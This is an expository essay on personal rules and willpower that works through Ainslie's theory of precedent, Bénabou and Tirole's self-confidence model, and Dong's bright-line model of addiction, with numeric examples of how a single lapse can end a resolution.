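The hardest objection to the theory is that today's choice can be evidence of later choices without affecting them. Suppose that half of the people who make a resolution are steady and will keep it on every later occasion, whatever they do today. The other half are waverers, who will break it every time after today. Steady people also keep it today nine times out of ten, and waverers one time out of ten. For someone who doesn't know which kind of person they are, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. The gap of 0.8 is more than large enough for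 a series of ten choices, so by the condition, they should keep the rule. Yet nothing they do today will change what they do later. They are in the smoker's position, except that the angel has not told them which future to expect, and taking the 60 would leave them 10 better off in either case.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. An extremely reliable predictor has already put either $1 million or nothing in a closed box. A person may take that box alone or together with another box that holds $1,000. The predictor put the million in only if it predicted that the person would take the closed box alone. Orthodox decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because that yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds, but people who take both almost always find the closed box empty. Ainslie reports that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky put the problem to students and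 found that they commonly favoured taking the closed box alone. Shafir and Tversky considered this magical thinking, since the students seemed to feel that their choice could affect what was already in the box.

People also act this way outside puzzles. In a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Tversky, participants kept their hands in painfully cold water for longer if they believed that doing so indicated a strong heart. Enduring cold water does not strengthen the heart, so they were only producing a sign of good health. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec call such behaviour self-signalling, and model it by assuming that people value a choice partly for what it reveals about their own character. If resolutions work this way, a person who refuses a drink to prove that they are strong-willed may only be improving their opinion of themselves.

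In *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, the philosopher Richard Holton (2009) puts the problem to Ainslie as two conditionals: if I hold out now, I will hold out in future, and if I don't, I won't. Holton asks whether these give a person accurate information. People who know they are sending themselves a signal interfere with it. A participant who keeps a hand in the water only to get a good result learns nothing about their heart, and someone who gives to charity to feel like an altruist may not be one. But Holton suggests that resisting temptation is different, because the behaviour does not indicate any further hidden state. Someone who refrains from smoking to see themselves as able to refrain is still refraining.

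This is a good reply about today, and it can be extended to tomorrow. A smoker who holds out because of the precedent learns that the thought of a precedent was enough to stop them. They can have the same thought tomorrow, so today's choice is still evidence about tomorrow's, even though they know why they made it. But it doesn't follow that holding out today makes them more likely to hold out tomorrow, because a steady person could learn the same thing and would have held out tomorrow anyway.

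Ainslie closes that gap with recursive self-prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already made its prediction when the person chooses. The smoker's later choices are still to come, and she will make them partly on the basis of how likely she thinks she is to succeed. If she holds out today, she will think success more likely tomorrow, so resisting will seem more worthwhile and she will be more likely to do it. Her choice today influences her later conduct because it gives her later self evidence. Ainslie suggests that people favour the single box in Newcomb's problem because they treat it like this familiar situation, in which they themselves are the reliable predictor. This is a guess, since people might choose the single box simply because those who do so end up rich, but his account of resolutions doesn't depend on that guess.

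Ainslie is less convincing when he extends the argument to Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided whom to save and worked hard for signs that they were among the saved. He points out that good works might remain valid evidence of salvation even if people do them to get that evidence. That may be so, but the works can't change God's decision, whereas the smoker's present choice can affect later ones.

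The objection therefore limits how much of the gap between p and q a person should count, but it doesn't defeat the theory. Part of the gap exists because today's choice reveals a character the person already has, and only the rest comes from the choice's effect on later confidence and conduct. Imperfect memory can add to that effect, since people often remember what they did after forgetting why. In the running example with ten choices, the effect alone would have to reach 0.61 to justify holding out. People who attribute the whole gap to the effect will resist more than the facts warrant, which may serve their long-term interests well. Their belief can even become true, because someone convinced that one breach will end the rule is more likely to give up after a breach, which lowers q.

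### Whether people see their choices this way

Direct evidence on this is scarce because experimenters can tie choices together or suggest a link between them, but cannot easily vary what a person privately expects of themselves. Ainslie admits that this half of the theory "does not lend itself to experimental test", which is largely why he relies on thought experiments.

Ainslie interviewed people who were trying to break a bad habit and asked whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow. They were almost as likely to say no as yes. He takes this as a sign that people notice little about how their own willpower works, and he thinks they usually perceive a precedent only tacitly. People can act on expectations they can't describe, but p and q are supposed to be the person's own expectations, so people's denial that the two differ counts against the theory. Some of the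 people who said no may be keeping their resolutions by other means.

In an experiment reported in 2019, the economists Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had about two hundred adults do a long, boring task twice, a week apart. Before the first session, they asked participants how much they expected it to change their forecasts for the second. Participants showed little awareness that they could learn much about the second week from how they behaved in the first. However, they had not resolved to do any particular amount of work, so they had no rule that a poor first session could have put at risk.

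## How one lapse can end a rule

Someone who has made a rule does have something to lose from one bad evening. The person expects to keep the rule later with probability p if they keep it now, and with probability q if they break it now. In the running example with ten choices in view, the later rewards add S = 16.3 to the value of patience, and the temptation is worth 10. The rule holds while (p − q) × S is at least 10, so p must exceed q by at least about 0.61. A lapse can change p and q enough to end the rule, even if the temptation and the later rewards stay the same.

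A person who puts p at 0.8 and q at 0.1 has a stake of 11.4, so they hold out. If the immediate reward is worth 62 instead of 60 one evening, the temptation rises to 12 and they give in. Next time the reward is worth 60 again, but they remember giving in, and what they do depends on how they explain the lapse. The figures below are only illustrative.

| The person's view | p | q | Stake | Faced with a temptation of 10 |
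|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lapse | 0.80 | 0.10 | 11.4 | Keeps the rule |
| After it: "my will is weak" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 7.4 | Breaks the rule |
| After it: "that evening was unusual" | 0.75 | 0.10 | 10.6 | Keeps the rule |

The person who blames their will now gives in to a temptation that they resisted a week earlier. This second lapse is more evidence that their will is weak. If it lowers p to 0.3 and q to 0.03, the stake falls to 4.4, and they will give in even to mild temptations. In a chapter on addiction and dissociation, Ainslie (1999) describes the same loop, in which a lapse suggests that the person's will is weak, "a diagnosis that may actually weaken his will". The loop can start before anyone breaks a rule. In Ainslie's account, a dieter who spots a loophole has to allow for the chance that she will use it and later judge that she lapsed. That chance alone makes her less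 confident in the diet, which gives her less reason to refuse the food.

The damage comes from p falling further than q. If both fell by the same amount, the stake would not change. A lapse can even strengthen a rule for someone who was too sure of recovering from one. With p at 0.85 and q at 0.3, the stake is only 9.0, so this person breaks the rule, expecting to resume it easily. If resuming proves hard, q might fall to 0.1 and p only to 0.8, which raises the stake to 11.4.

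Lapses could also spread without a loss of confidence. Brown (2008), in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, models a person for whom giving in strengthens the next temptation and refusing weakens it. In the running example, a lapse that raised the temptation from 10 to 12 would defeat the rule even if p and q stayed at 0.8 and 0.1. Reassuring this person about their willpower would not help, since they never doubted it. Both effects may well occur in a real relapse, and the sequence of lapses alone would not show which one caused it.

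### Why one loss outweighs many gains

Victorian writers on the will already believed that lapses count for more than successes. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain described moral habits as a contest between two hostile powers, in which one victory for the worse power "undoes the effect of many conquests" by the better. William James quoted Bain with approval in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) and compared a lapse to dropping a ball of string while carefully winding it. James thought that continuous practice trains the nervous system to act reliably, but this doesn't explain why a lapse should weaken a habit more than a success strengthens it.

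The theory of precedent can explain how one lapse ends a rule. Suppose that steady people break a resolution one time in a hundred, while waverers break it half the time. For someone unsure which kind of person they are, each success roughly doubles the odds that they are steady, because steady people succeed about twice as often. A lapse divides those odds by 50, because waverers lapse fifty times as often, so it takes nearly six successes to make up for one lapse. If waverers resisted nine times out of ten, it would take about 24, because each success would then be little evidence of steadiness.

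The calculation also supports James's advice to allow no exception until a new habit is secure. Someone who starts out 50% sure of being steady will be about 97% sure after five successes. A lapse at that point lowers this to 38%, but after twenty successes the same lapse makes almost no difference.

Bain's asymmetry holds only if steady people hardly ever lapse. If steady people kept a resolution nine times out of ten and waverers one time in ten, a lapse would cancel exactly one success. Even committed runners miss days, so one missed run is weak evidence that someone who has resolved to run every day is a waverer.

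### People who don't know how strong their will is

Bénabou and Tirole consider an extreme form of the asymmetry. In their basic model, strong-willed people never lapse, so a single remembered lapse proves that a person's will is weak. The model covers two days, each with a morning and an afternoon. In the morning, the person either indulges or tries to abstain. If they try to abstain, they face a craving in the afternoon and either persevere or give up.

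Suppose that indulging from the morning is worth 4. Giving up in the afternoon is worth 6, because half a day of abstinence does some good. Persevering is worth 10, minus 3 for discomfort, for a total of 7. Seen in advance, trying and then giving up is therefore better than not trying at all.

Temptation distorts both decisions. For the morning decision, the model divides the immediate pleasure of indulging, worth 4, by a number γ, here 0.625, so it feels like 6.4. For the afternoon decision, it divides the discomfort of persevering, which is 3, by the person's strength of will, β. The discomfort feels like 3 to a strong-willed person, whose β is 1, and like 5 to a weak-willed person, whose β is 0.6. Persevering is worth 4 more than giving up, before counting the discomfort. With nothing else at stake, strong-willed people therefore persevere and weak-willed people give up.

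The person doesn't know their willpower, β, in the morning. They discover it in the afternoon, when the craving comes, but by the next day they can no longer recall how strong the craving felt. They have to judge their willpower from what they did, but if they gave up, they remember it only with probability λ. If they forget, they cannot tell that day from one on which they held out.

Reasonable evidence supports this kind of forgetting. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who found that patients' reports during painful medical procedures differed systematically from their later assessments. People also tend to remember their successes better than their failures.

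On the second morning, the person has some confidence, ρ, that they are strong-willed. Trying is worth 7 if they are and 6 if they are not, and they compare this with the 6.4 that indulging seems to offer. They try only if:

7ρ + 6(1 − ρ) ≥ 6.4

This gives a threshold of ρ = 0.4. In this model, a rule collapses when ρ falls below that threshold and the person stops trying to abstain, although trying would be better for them whether they are strong or weak.

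A weak-willed person therefore has a reason to resist on the first afternoon. Persevering then feels like a net loss of 1, because the discomfort feels like 5 and the gain is 4. But if the person lapses and remembers it, they won't try on the second day and will get 4 that day instead of 6. If λ is the probability of remembering a lapse, the expected loss from lapsing is 2λ, which exceeds 1 only if λ is above one half. If people forget their lapses more than half the time, the weak-willed always give in.

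### Confidence and memory

Proposition 1 of the paper describes what people do when lapses are memorable enough. Strong-willed people who try always persevere. The behaviour of weak-willed people depends on how confident they were at the start:

- **At 0.4 or above,** weak-willed people also persevere on the first day, because they have enough confidence to protect.
- **At intermediate levels,** they persevere only some of the time, and less often the lower their confidence.
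- **At very low levels,** nobody tries at all. With λ at 0.75, this happens below about 0.14.

For the intermediate case, suppose initial confidence is 0.3 and λ is 0.75. If every weak-willed person held out, a first day without a lapse would be no evidence of a strong will, and confidence would stay at 0.3, too low for a second attempt. In equilibrium, weak-willed people hold out 52% of the time. Enough of them lapse that remembering no lapse raises confidence to exactly 0.4, the minimum needed for a second attempt. One person in four remembers a lapse and stops trying. If people remembered every lapse, the weak-willed would hold out 64% of the time.

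Two objections are easier to answer with this model than with Ainslie's version. The first is that a weak-willed person who holds out on the first afternoon is confusing evidence with causation. In the model, they know at that moment that their will is weak, and they persevere to affect what they will believe once they have forgotten the craving. The second is that the series needs to have an unknown end. In the model, two days are enough, although the weak-willed always give in on the last afternoon because there is no later self whose beliefs they could affect.

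It also implies that enforced sobriety can make someone less likely to try to abstain later. Someone who starts with confidence of 0.3 and spends the first day locked in a clinic learns nothing about their will, so their confidence stays at 0.3 and they don't try to abstain when they leave. If they had been left alone on the first day, they would have had an even chance of trying again on the second. Bénabou and Tirole find that outside control does more good than harm for people with even less confidence, who would not have tried at all.

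They acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether rules work through this kind of reputation with oneself. The model fits a first serious attempt better than a tenth, because someone who has relapsed nine times already has plenty of evidence about their will and should learn little from another lapse. The assumption that strong-willed people never lapse also makes the collapse unrealistically complete. They relax that assumption by letting cravings vary, which gives people honest excuses as well as dishonest ones.

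### Why a threat might not be enough

A simpler theory would assume that people know exactly how strong their will is and so have nothing to learn about it. Such a person could resolve that one drink would end their abstinence for good. If every later self would carry out this threat, no self would have a reason to take the first drink.

Bénabou and Tirole reject this approach for two reasons. Threats of this kind can support an unlimited number of different rules, so the theory would not predict which one a person follows. The threat is also hard to believe. On the morning after a drink, the person would do better to forgive the lapse and start again, and nobody else would enforce the punishment. Anyone who expects to forgive themselves has little reason to refuse the drink. Lost confidence cannot be waived in this way, because people cannot simply decide to disregard what they have learned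 about themselves.

In *Poverty and Self-Control* (2015), the economists Douglas Bernheim, Debraj Ray and Şevin Yeltekin kept the threats but asked which ones a person would carry out. Their model has a quasi-hyperbolic saver who knows their own preferences and so learns nothing from overspending. The harshest punishment that the saver's later selves would carry out is a spending binge of at most two periods, followed by a return to saving. The later self enjoys the binge, but the self considering the first lapse wants that money kept for later, so the threat can deter it. The threat is weak for people with hardly any savings, because they have little left to squander and can't borrow more, so poverty can undermine the rules that would help them escape it.

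The two theories predict different things about the days after a lapse. If a lapse destroys confidence, the person should stop trying until something restores it, but if it only sets off a punishment, they should overindulge briefly and then resume the rule with their confidence intact. Someone who spends wildly for a weekend and is back on budget by Monday fits the second account better. Bénabou and Tirole's model covers only two days, so it cannot show how long a collapse would last. Bernheim and colleagues' account still has the problem of forgiveness, since a saver could forgive the lapse and skip the binge. But a binge is tempting, so it is a more believable threat than a lifetime of drinking that the person doesn't want.

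### The incentive to forget

People cannot easily dismiss what a lapse has taught them, but they may be able to forget it. Knowing that they will remember a lapse helps them before a temptation, but once they have lapsed, they would be better off without the memory. Ainslie compares them to a country that has threatened war over a certain event, which then happens. The country wants neither to fight nor to lose credibility, so it looks for a way not to have noticed. Similarly, people on a tight budget cannot account for what they have spent, and dieters who believe they hardly eat still put on weight. Forgetting a lapse removes that lapse's danger, but it makes the person more likely to overlook the next one.

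Bénabou and Tirole show how a diary can help even though nothing forces anyone to keep it honestly. People who held out have a reason to record it, because the entry will encourage them tomorrow. People who gave in leave the page blank if a convincing lie would take too much effort or other evidence is likely to expose it. Tomorrow they will interpret the blank page as a lapse, so they don't have to confess. Under these conditions, the weak-willed hold out more often than they would without the diary. The same reasoning applies to people who review their conduct every evening or keep money for luxuries in a separate envelope.

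### Lapse districts

People can confine a lapse to one kind of situation instead of forgetting it. A man who has lost his temper with an incompetent clerk may conclude that he cannot control himself with incompetent clerks, and so avoid concluding that he cannot control himself at all. Ainslie calls the area in which a person no longer attempts self-control a "lapse district", after the districts where Victorian cities tolerated vice they lacked the political will to suppress. His other examples are people who decide they cannot help panicking when they speak in public, or smoking after meals.

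This protects confidence everywhere else but makes the failure permanent. Inside the district, the person expects to fail whatever they do now, so p falls to about q. Almost nothing is then at stake, and the person gives in to any temptation. Each failure confirms the expectation. Eventually the situation seems to trigger the behaviour without any choice, and if the behaviour does enough harm, a clinician may call it a symptom.

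The district also weakens the rule outside its borders because it removes choices from the series, and a large district can make the rule fail there too. Take a smoker with twenty choices in view, for whom p is 0.75 and q is 0.1. If every later choice is in the series, the stake is 14.2. If smoking after meals takes up every third later choice, the stake falls to 10.5, which is still enough for the smoker to resist a temptation of 10. If it takes up every second one, the stake falls to 8.0, and the smoker will give in between meals as well.

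Districts can also cause lapses. Because people still care about their long-term interests when they are tempted, they give in more readily where a clear boundary would limit the damage. Ainslie gives the examples of a spendthrift who abandons a budget because he is on holiday, and an alcoholic who drinks only after finishing a project or an election campaign. Once a district exists, people can give in to other temptations within it. Someone on a drinking binge may also suspend rules about fidelity, temper and money, particularly if other people are willing to blame the alcohol.

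A district can have a boundary in time, as it does in a binge. A drinker may have a firm rule while sober and none after the first drink, which marks the start of the district. The bout ends in exhaustion, and the rule returns until the next slip. Ainslie thinks smoking never takes this form because it satisfies the appetite too quickly, so smokers need some other cue, such as a meal, to separate the times when they try to resist from the times when they don't.

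Bénabou and Tirole also explain why people might want lapse districts. If willpower is much the same from one activity to another, failing at a diet gives a person reason to doubt that they can finish a book. Every temptation then matters more, which helps self-control but can also make people too strict with themselves. In their lecture slides on the model, they describe a lapse district as a way to limit these effects. People who tell themselves that resisting is unusually hard in one activity can fail at it without concluding that their will is weak.

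### When a lapse should not spread

The theory does not imply that every lapse leads to collapse. A lapse should do little lasting damage under any of these conditions:

- **The person had confidence to spare.** With p at 0.95 and q at 0.1, the stake is 13.9. Even if a lapse lowers p to 0.75, the remaining 10.6 is enough.
- **The lapse is weak evidence,** because the person has a long record of success or because even steady people sometimes break this kind of rule.
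- **The person blames circumstances that seldom recur,** and will still believe that explanation at the next temptation.
- **Recovery proves harder than expected.** The person then has more reason to avoid another lapse, provided that they haven't also lost confidence in keeping the rule.
- **The next temptations are small.** A stake of 7.4 is too little to resist an immediate 60, but it is enough to resist an immediate 57, and each success can help to rebuild confidence.
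- **The rule has other support.** Someone who can rely on a locked cupboard or a watchful friend does not depend entirely on their own record.

In the worst case, none of these conditions holds, and the person has already broken every promise they can think of making to themselves. Ainslie compares this state to bankruptcy, because the addict can no longer propose any bargain that their later selves would trust. He thinks Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to stay sober one day at a time to restart the bargaining when trust is low. Someone who wouldn't believe their own promise to stay sober for life may still believe a promise to stay sober until tonight.

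But a short promise also puts less at stake. In the running example, the next choice alone adds only 4.3 to the value of patience, far less than the temptation of 10. If the arithmetic is roughly right, someone starting again with so little trust will need other help in the first days, such as company, distance from the bottle or a drug that reduces the craving.

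## Bright lines, exceptions and the cost of rigid rules

Anyone who makes a rule, or remakes one after a lapse, has to decide where to draw the boundary. A person who wants to drink less could resolve never to drink, to stop at two drinks, or to drink sensibly. The resolution to drink sensibly is the hardest to keep, because the person has to judge what is sensible while already drinking. A limit of two is easier to check, even after a drink, but it has a weakness that a rule of never drinking doesn't.

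In *The Dangers of Willpower*, Ainslie (1999) explains this weakness with a term borrowed from lawyers and negotiators, the "bright line", which is a boundary that stands out uniquely from the others people might propose. Negotiators who settle on one are less likely to reopen the question whenever their bargaining strength shifts a little, because no nearby boundary stands out as clearly. Someone giving up heroin has a bright line between some heroin and none, but a dieter has to eat, so she must make a judgement at every meal. She can nearly always find a plausible exception, then a slightly larger one, until the diet is useless even though she never clearly broke it.

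According to Ainslie, a rule is enforceable if the person can tell whether a given choice falls under it, and if the rule stands out from others that could replace it. The two-drink limit meets the first condition but not the second. Someone who wants a third drink can argue that the first was small, or that dinner ran unusually long. If they accept that argument, they will have no better reason to refuse a fourth. An abstainer can move the boundary too, but only by starting to drink again, which is hard to mistake for keeping the rule.

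This weakens the motive for keeping the rule. In the running example with ten choices in view, the stake is (p − q) × 16.3 and must match a temptation of 10. A first drink after a year of none is strong evidence of further lapses, so q, the chance of keeping the rule after a breach, might be 0.1. With p at 0.8, the stake is then 11.4. A third drink after two is much weaker evidence. If q is still 0.6, the stake is only 3.3 and the person pours the third drink, though they also have less to recover from afterwards.

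### "Just this once"

In every version of the running example, indulging today and following the rule from tomorrow beats steady patience. A person with a rule tries to carry out that plan by finding an exception. If they will still regard the rule as intact tomorrow, p equals q, and taking today's 10 puts no later rewards at risk. So a tempted person always has a motive to find an exception. As Ainslie points out, people can usually get even illegal drugs without much delay, so much of temptation comes from finding a reason that permits the drug rather than from having it nearby.

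Accepting an excuse also sets a precedent for accepting it whenever it comes up again. Suppose the same excuse will be available on a fraction f of later occasions. Using it today gains 10 but loses f × 16.3 in later rewards, so at the moment of temptation it seems worthwhile whenever f is below 0.61, even if it would apply half the time. Ten days ahead, the same person would reject the excuse, because from that distance they prefer the 100 on every ordinary occasion. Someone who wants exceptions should therefore choose them well before they are needed.

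A safe exception to a personal rule is rare, recognisable in advance and not available on demand. Ainslie refers to William James's list of drunkards' excuses, one of which is that it is Christmas Day. That excuse meets all three criteria, because Christmas comes once a year, on a fixed date that the drinker can't bring forward. The drinker also says that he feels cold, or that the drink is already in the glass and it would be a sin to waste it. Those excuses aren't safe, because he can feel cold on most winter evenings and can fill the glass himself.

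It is easy to underestimate how often exceptions will arise, because excuses that are individually rare can be common in total. A promotion, a toothache and a visiting cousin might each come up once a year, but someone who accepts these and every equally good excuse will have one most weeks. The relevant f is therefore the combined frequency of all the excuses the person would accept, which makes a short list of dates safer than a category such as "special occasions".

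The person also has to see the choice afterwards as an exception rather than a lapse. Ainslie notes that fear of later judging it a lapse can make people refuse things they could safely have allowed.

### A threshold in addictive use

The economist Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, shows how a line could hold without any uncertainty about willpower. In each period, a person divides a fixed income between an addictive good and everything else. Past use builds up a stock, which fades over time:

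next stock = ρ × present stock + present use

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. A larger stock makes the person worse off and makes further use more attractive. The person discounts quasi-hyperbolically, putting extra weight on the present, and knows this. At each date they do what seems best at the time, given how they expect to respond later to whatever stock they then have.

With ρ = 0.5, half the stock carries over to the next evening, so two drinks every evening keep it at 4. One evening of three drinks raises it to 5. Dong defines a bright line as a level of stock such that a stock just below it may rise to the line but never past it, while a stock just above it climbs to a much higher level and stays there. If the line is at 4, the evening of three drinks leads to permanently heavier drinking.

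The deterrent in Dong's model is that a lapse changes what the person will want later. A larger stock strengthens later cravings, and each later self drinks more partly because it expects the selves after it to do the same. Dong considers this relapse a better match for addiction because it is permanent, whereas the spending binge in Bernheim and colleagues' model lasts at most two periods.

The main results assume that the person cares enough about the distant future:

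- **Necessity.** Without a bright line, the person ends up using excessively, even from a low starting stock. "Excessively" means more than a person with stable preferences would use if they gave the future as a whole the same weight, so impatience alone doesn't account for it. A person without a line eventually makes up for any small overindulgence, so they have little reason to avoid one.
- **Sufficiency.** With a bright line, someone who starts below it never falls into excessive use.
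- **Efficiency.** If past use also strengthens cravings enough, then for any pattern of behaviour without a bright line there is one with a line that is at least as good for the person at every date and sometimes better. This holds for starting stocks near the line or above it.

In Dong's efficiency result, the better pattern changes behaviour only at and below the line. It therefore makes no difference to the future of a heavy drinker who starts well above the line. People with stable preferences don't adopt bright lines in this model. Neither do people who wrongly believe that their impatience will disappear tomorrow, at least in the version with quadratic utility.

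### Why a shock breaks a limit but not abstinence

Dong finds that the stricter line is less brittle when a small, unexpected craving lasts a single period.

A drinker whose line is at 4 and whose stock has settled there must be exactly indifferent between staying at 4 and starting the climb to heavy drinking. If they preferred the climb, they would already have begun it. If they clearly preferred to stay, they would also want to return to 4 after a small breach, and they could. After an evening of three drinks, one and a half the next evening would bring the stock back to exactly 4. A breach would then have no lasting consequence, so the line would not deter it. The threat that a breach will lead to heavy drinking is believable only when the two options are evenly balanced, which means that any extra craving is enough to start the climb.

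An abstainer has a stock of zero. One drink raises it to 1. If they never drink again, it falls to 0.5, then 0.25, but never returns to zero. Since no later self can undo the first drink, the threat doesn't depend on the options being evenly balanced. The abstainer can prefer abstinence by some margin, and a craving smaller than that margin won't break the rule. In the running example, the moderate drinker faces a temptation of 10 with a stake of exactly 10, while the abstainer might have a stake of 13.

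The argument assumes the person believes that after the shock they will behave as they always would have at each level of stock. A craving that made them expect more cravings, or doubt themselves, could do more damage. A large enough craving breaks either line. The moderate drinker is also exposed because use in the model drifts up to the line, leaving no room for error. Deliberately staying below the line gives some protection, which is why Dong recommends drinking less in the days before a party. A line at abstinence is no use to someone who overeats, and it is possible only under certain conditions, such as an intermediate degree of present bias and a drug harmful enough that a patient person would choose none.

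A more serious difficulty is that the stock never returns to zero. By Dong's definition, anyone whose stock is even slightly above an abstinence line drifts upwards. Taken literally, the line protects only people who have never used the drug, or whose treatment has removed every trace of its effects. Yet Dong uses the result to explain the approach of Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members have usually drunk for years, and why over 90% of American addiction programmes aim at abstinence. The argument is more plausible if the stock is a record of conduct instead of a physical residue. Someone who has been sober since a certain date has a perfect record from that date, and if they drink, later restraint can't remove the drink from the record. That is close to Ainslie's idea of precedent, although a person can always start a new record.

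The model also doesn't explain why a person has one line and not another. Dong proves that if someone is patient enough in the long run, any level in a range just below the ideal can serve as a line. Nothing in the proof prevents a person who has slipped past 4 from deciding that the line was really at 4.2. Ainslie's definition helps explain why some lines are harder to redraw, because it requires a bright line to stand out from its neighbours. A limit of no drinks is bright in both Ainslie's sense and Dong's, while a limit of two is bright only in Dong's.

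### Excuses that nobody can check

Bénabou and Tirole extend their model of willpower to cover honest excuses. In the basic version, people judge their strength of will from whether they remember lapsing. In the extension, they remember every lapse but may forget whether the craving that day was mild or severe. Left to their impulses, strong-willed people would hold out on mild days and weak-willed people never would. Concern for their later confidence can change this and produce four patterns, which Bénabou and Tirole call behavioural rules.

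| Rule | Strong-willed, mild craving | Strong-willed, severe craving | Weak-willed, mild craving | Weak-willed, severe craving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Holds out | Gives in | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Holds out | Gives in | Holds out | Gives in |
| Bright-line | Holds out | Holds out | Holds out | Gives in |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Holds out | Gives in | Gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best of the four because it allows an exception exactly when the burden of holding out would be too great. People's ability to keep it depends on whether they can check later that the excuse was valid.

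In the earlier example, indulging from the morning was worth 4, trying and then giving up was worth 6, and persevering was worth 10 minus the discomfort. Suppose the discomfort is 3 on a mild day and 5 on a severe one, and one day in five is severe. On a severe day, persevering is worth only 5, so giving up is better. With these figures, a person will try again on the second day only if they are at least 50% confident that they have a strong will.

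Proposition 2 of the paper covers people who can always tell later whether a day was severe or mild. Someone who starts out 90% confident and gives in on a severe day remembers that the craving was severe, so their confidence stays at 90%. If they give in on a mild day, they know they had no excuse, conclude that their will is weak, and stop trying. A weak-willed person then loses 2 on the second day. Holding out on a mild day feels like a net loss of only 1, so they hold out, and the flexible rule works.

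Under Proposition 3, the person can never tell afterwards whether a day was mild or severe, so anyone who gives in on a mild day can suppose it was severe. If they assume they followed the flexible rule, a lapse is no evidence about their will. A weak-willed person then loses nothing by giving in every day, and the flexible rule fails. The person may allow for this by assuming that a weak-willed version of themselves always gives in. A lapse then lowers their confidence from 90% to 64%, which is still enough for them to try again. Because they can forgive the lapse, they end up following the impulsive rule.

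Someone who is only 60% confident can't be so forgiving, because on the same assumptions a lapse would reduce their confidence to 23% and they would stop trying. In this case the bright-line rule can hold, with the person treating any lapse as proof of a weak will, whatever the excuse. Weak-willed people then hold out on mild days, which is good for them. Strong-willed people hold out even on severe days, accepting a net loss of 1 to avoid losing 2.8 on the second day.

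A very confident person could also adopt the bright-line rule, because strict and forgiving interpretations of a lapse can both sustain themselves. Someone who expects to accept no excuses has to hold out, while someone who expects to be forgiving can relax. In this example, forgiveness is slightly better for the person who is 90% confident, yielding 13.4 over the two days instead of 13.3. A strict rule is worth more to people who have reason to doubt themselves.

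Between the two propositions, the flexible rule works only if people can check excuses often enough. For the person who starts at 90%, a false excuse must have at least a one-half chance of being exposed, because a weak-willed person gives up 1 by holding out and loses 2 if their excuse fails. Writing down the reason for an exception beforehand could help, as could asking somebody else to approve it. Bénabou and Tirole also show how people might keep a rule never to look for excuses. If people with a genuine excuse seldom need to search for one, someone who remembers spending half an hour composing a justification can take that as a sign that they had no genuine excuse.

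The model predicts that easier excuses will make weak-willed people laxer and strong-willed people stricter, because a strong-willed person who knows how easy excuses are to make will distrust even the honest ones. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

Bénabou and Tirole's model and Dong's both use the quasi-hyperbolic curve. Ainslie objects that Bénabou and Tirole rebuilt much of his theory on that curve, but the results of both models show that people can have reasons to adopt bright lines even if they don't discount along a pure hyperbola.

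### The side effects of willpower

Rules have drawbacks even when people keep them. Ainslie describes one called legalism, in which a choice matters more as a precedent than for its direct consequences. A dieter who refuses a slice of her daughter's birthday cake may hardly consider the cake or the birthday, because she is thinking about whether eating it would count as a lapse.

Taxi drivers may be an everyday example of the cost of a rigid rule. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence from Colin Camerer and colleagues that many New York drivers stop work only once they have earned a set amount for the day. They therefore go home early on busy days, when an hour's work earns the most, and stay out late on slow ones. They could earn more in the same number of hours by doing the reverse. But a driver who allowed himself to stop whenever business was slow would have an excuse to quit on many tiring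 nights. A later study disputes the finding, so the example is better as an illustration than as proof.

Legalism also favours goals that people can count. Ainslie observes that "eat what you will be glad of in retrospect" would be a better rule than any diet if people could enforce it, but a calorie limit is much easier to enforce. He cites experiments by Richard Herrnstein and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between a larger and a smaller sum of money, and taking the larger one made later rounds worse. When taking the larger sum reduced later payments, most participants soon learned to take the smaller one. When it lengthened later waits in a game of fixed length, they tended to keep taking the larger sum and earned less overall. Most changed their strategy once Herrnstein pointed out the waits. As Ainslie concedes, the experiments test what people notice rather than their self-control,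 but a rule can't cover something a person doesn't notice.

This helps to explain compulsion, in which a rule overrides both a short-term temptation and a deeper interest. Ainslie borrows an example from Jon Elster of a man who wants cream cake, wishes he didn't because he is vain about his figure, and also wishes he were less vain. He can make a rule against cake because he can tell when he has eaten some, but a rule against vanity would be far harder to apply, so he gives up the cake and stays vain. Similarly, someone who resolves to save as much money as possible may become a miser, and someone who resolves to avoid all risk may become too cautious to manage risk well.

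Compulsion also arises in the formal models. One case is the strong-willed person who accepts discomfort of 5 for a gain of 4. Bénabou and Tirole think such people might be better off if they could forget their lapses. In Dong's model, the prospect of permanent relapse can be so bad that a person keeps use below the level they would choose if their preferences were stable. Both papers give anorexia as an example. The models show how fear of a precedent could contribute to that illness, but they are not evidence that it does.

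The evidence for milder forms of excess is more direct. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson offered people a choice of prizes in real and hypothetical lotteries. About a quarter preferred a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, to cash of equal or greater value. They explained that they would only have spent the cash on something sensible, like the rent. When the alternative to cash was credit towards grocery bills, 92% took the cash. People who choose the massage seem to expect their own rules to stop them from buying one.

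As a side effect, rules also give people a motive to overlook their own lapses. A person can't decide to overlook a lapse, since they would then know about it. Ainslie thinks people find ways of not noticing by trial and error, and keep the ones that make them feel better without knowing why.

Ainslie suggests that at its extreme this could contribute to dissociation, in which people lose access to memories of what they did in another state of mind. He cites studies that found dissociative disorders in 39% of 100 patients with substance abuse and in 41% of 265 male veterans in a treatment programme. He acknowledges that these figures suggest a connection but don't show what it is. Trauma could lead to both dissociation and substance abuse, and another study he cites found post-traumatic stress disorder in 59% of the women in a drug rehabilitation programme.

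### When a strict rule is worth its cost

A strict rule rules out indulging even on some occasions when it would be better. Suppose a temptation comes up every five days, and an ordinary lapse gives up a later reward worth 100 for an immediate one worth 60, a loss of 40 before counting any effect on later choices. On a special occasion such as a wedding, the immediate reward is worth 130, so refusing it loses 30. If one such occasion comes up a year, a single extra lapse would outweigh the gain from allowing it. If two come up every month, allowing them gains 720 a year, and it would take 18 extra lapses a year to cancel that.

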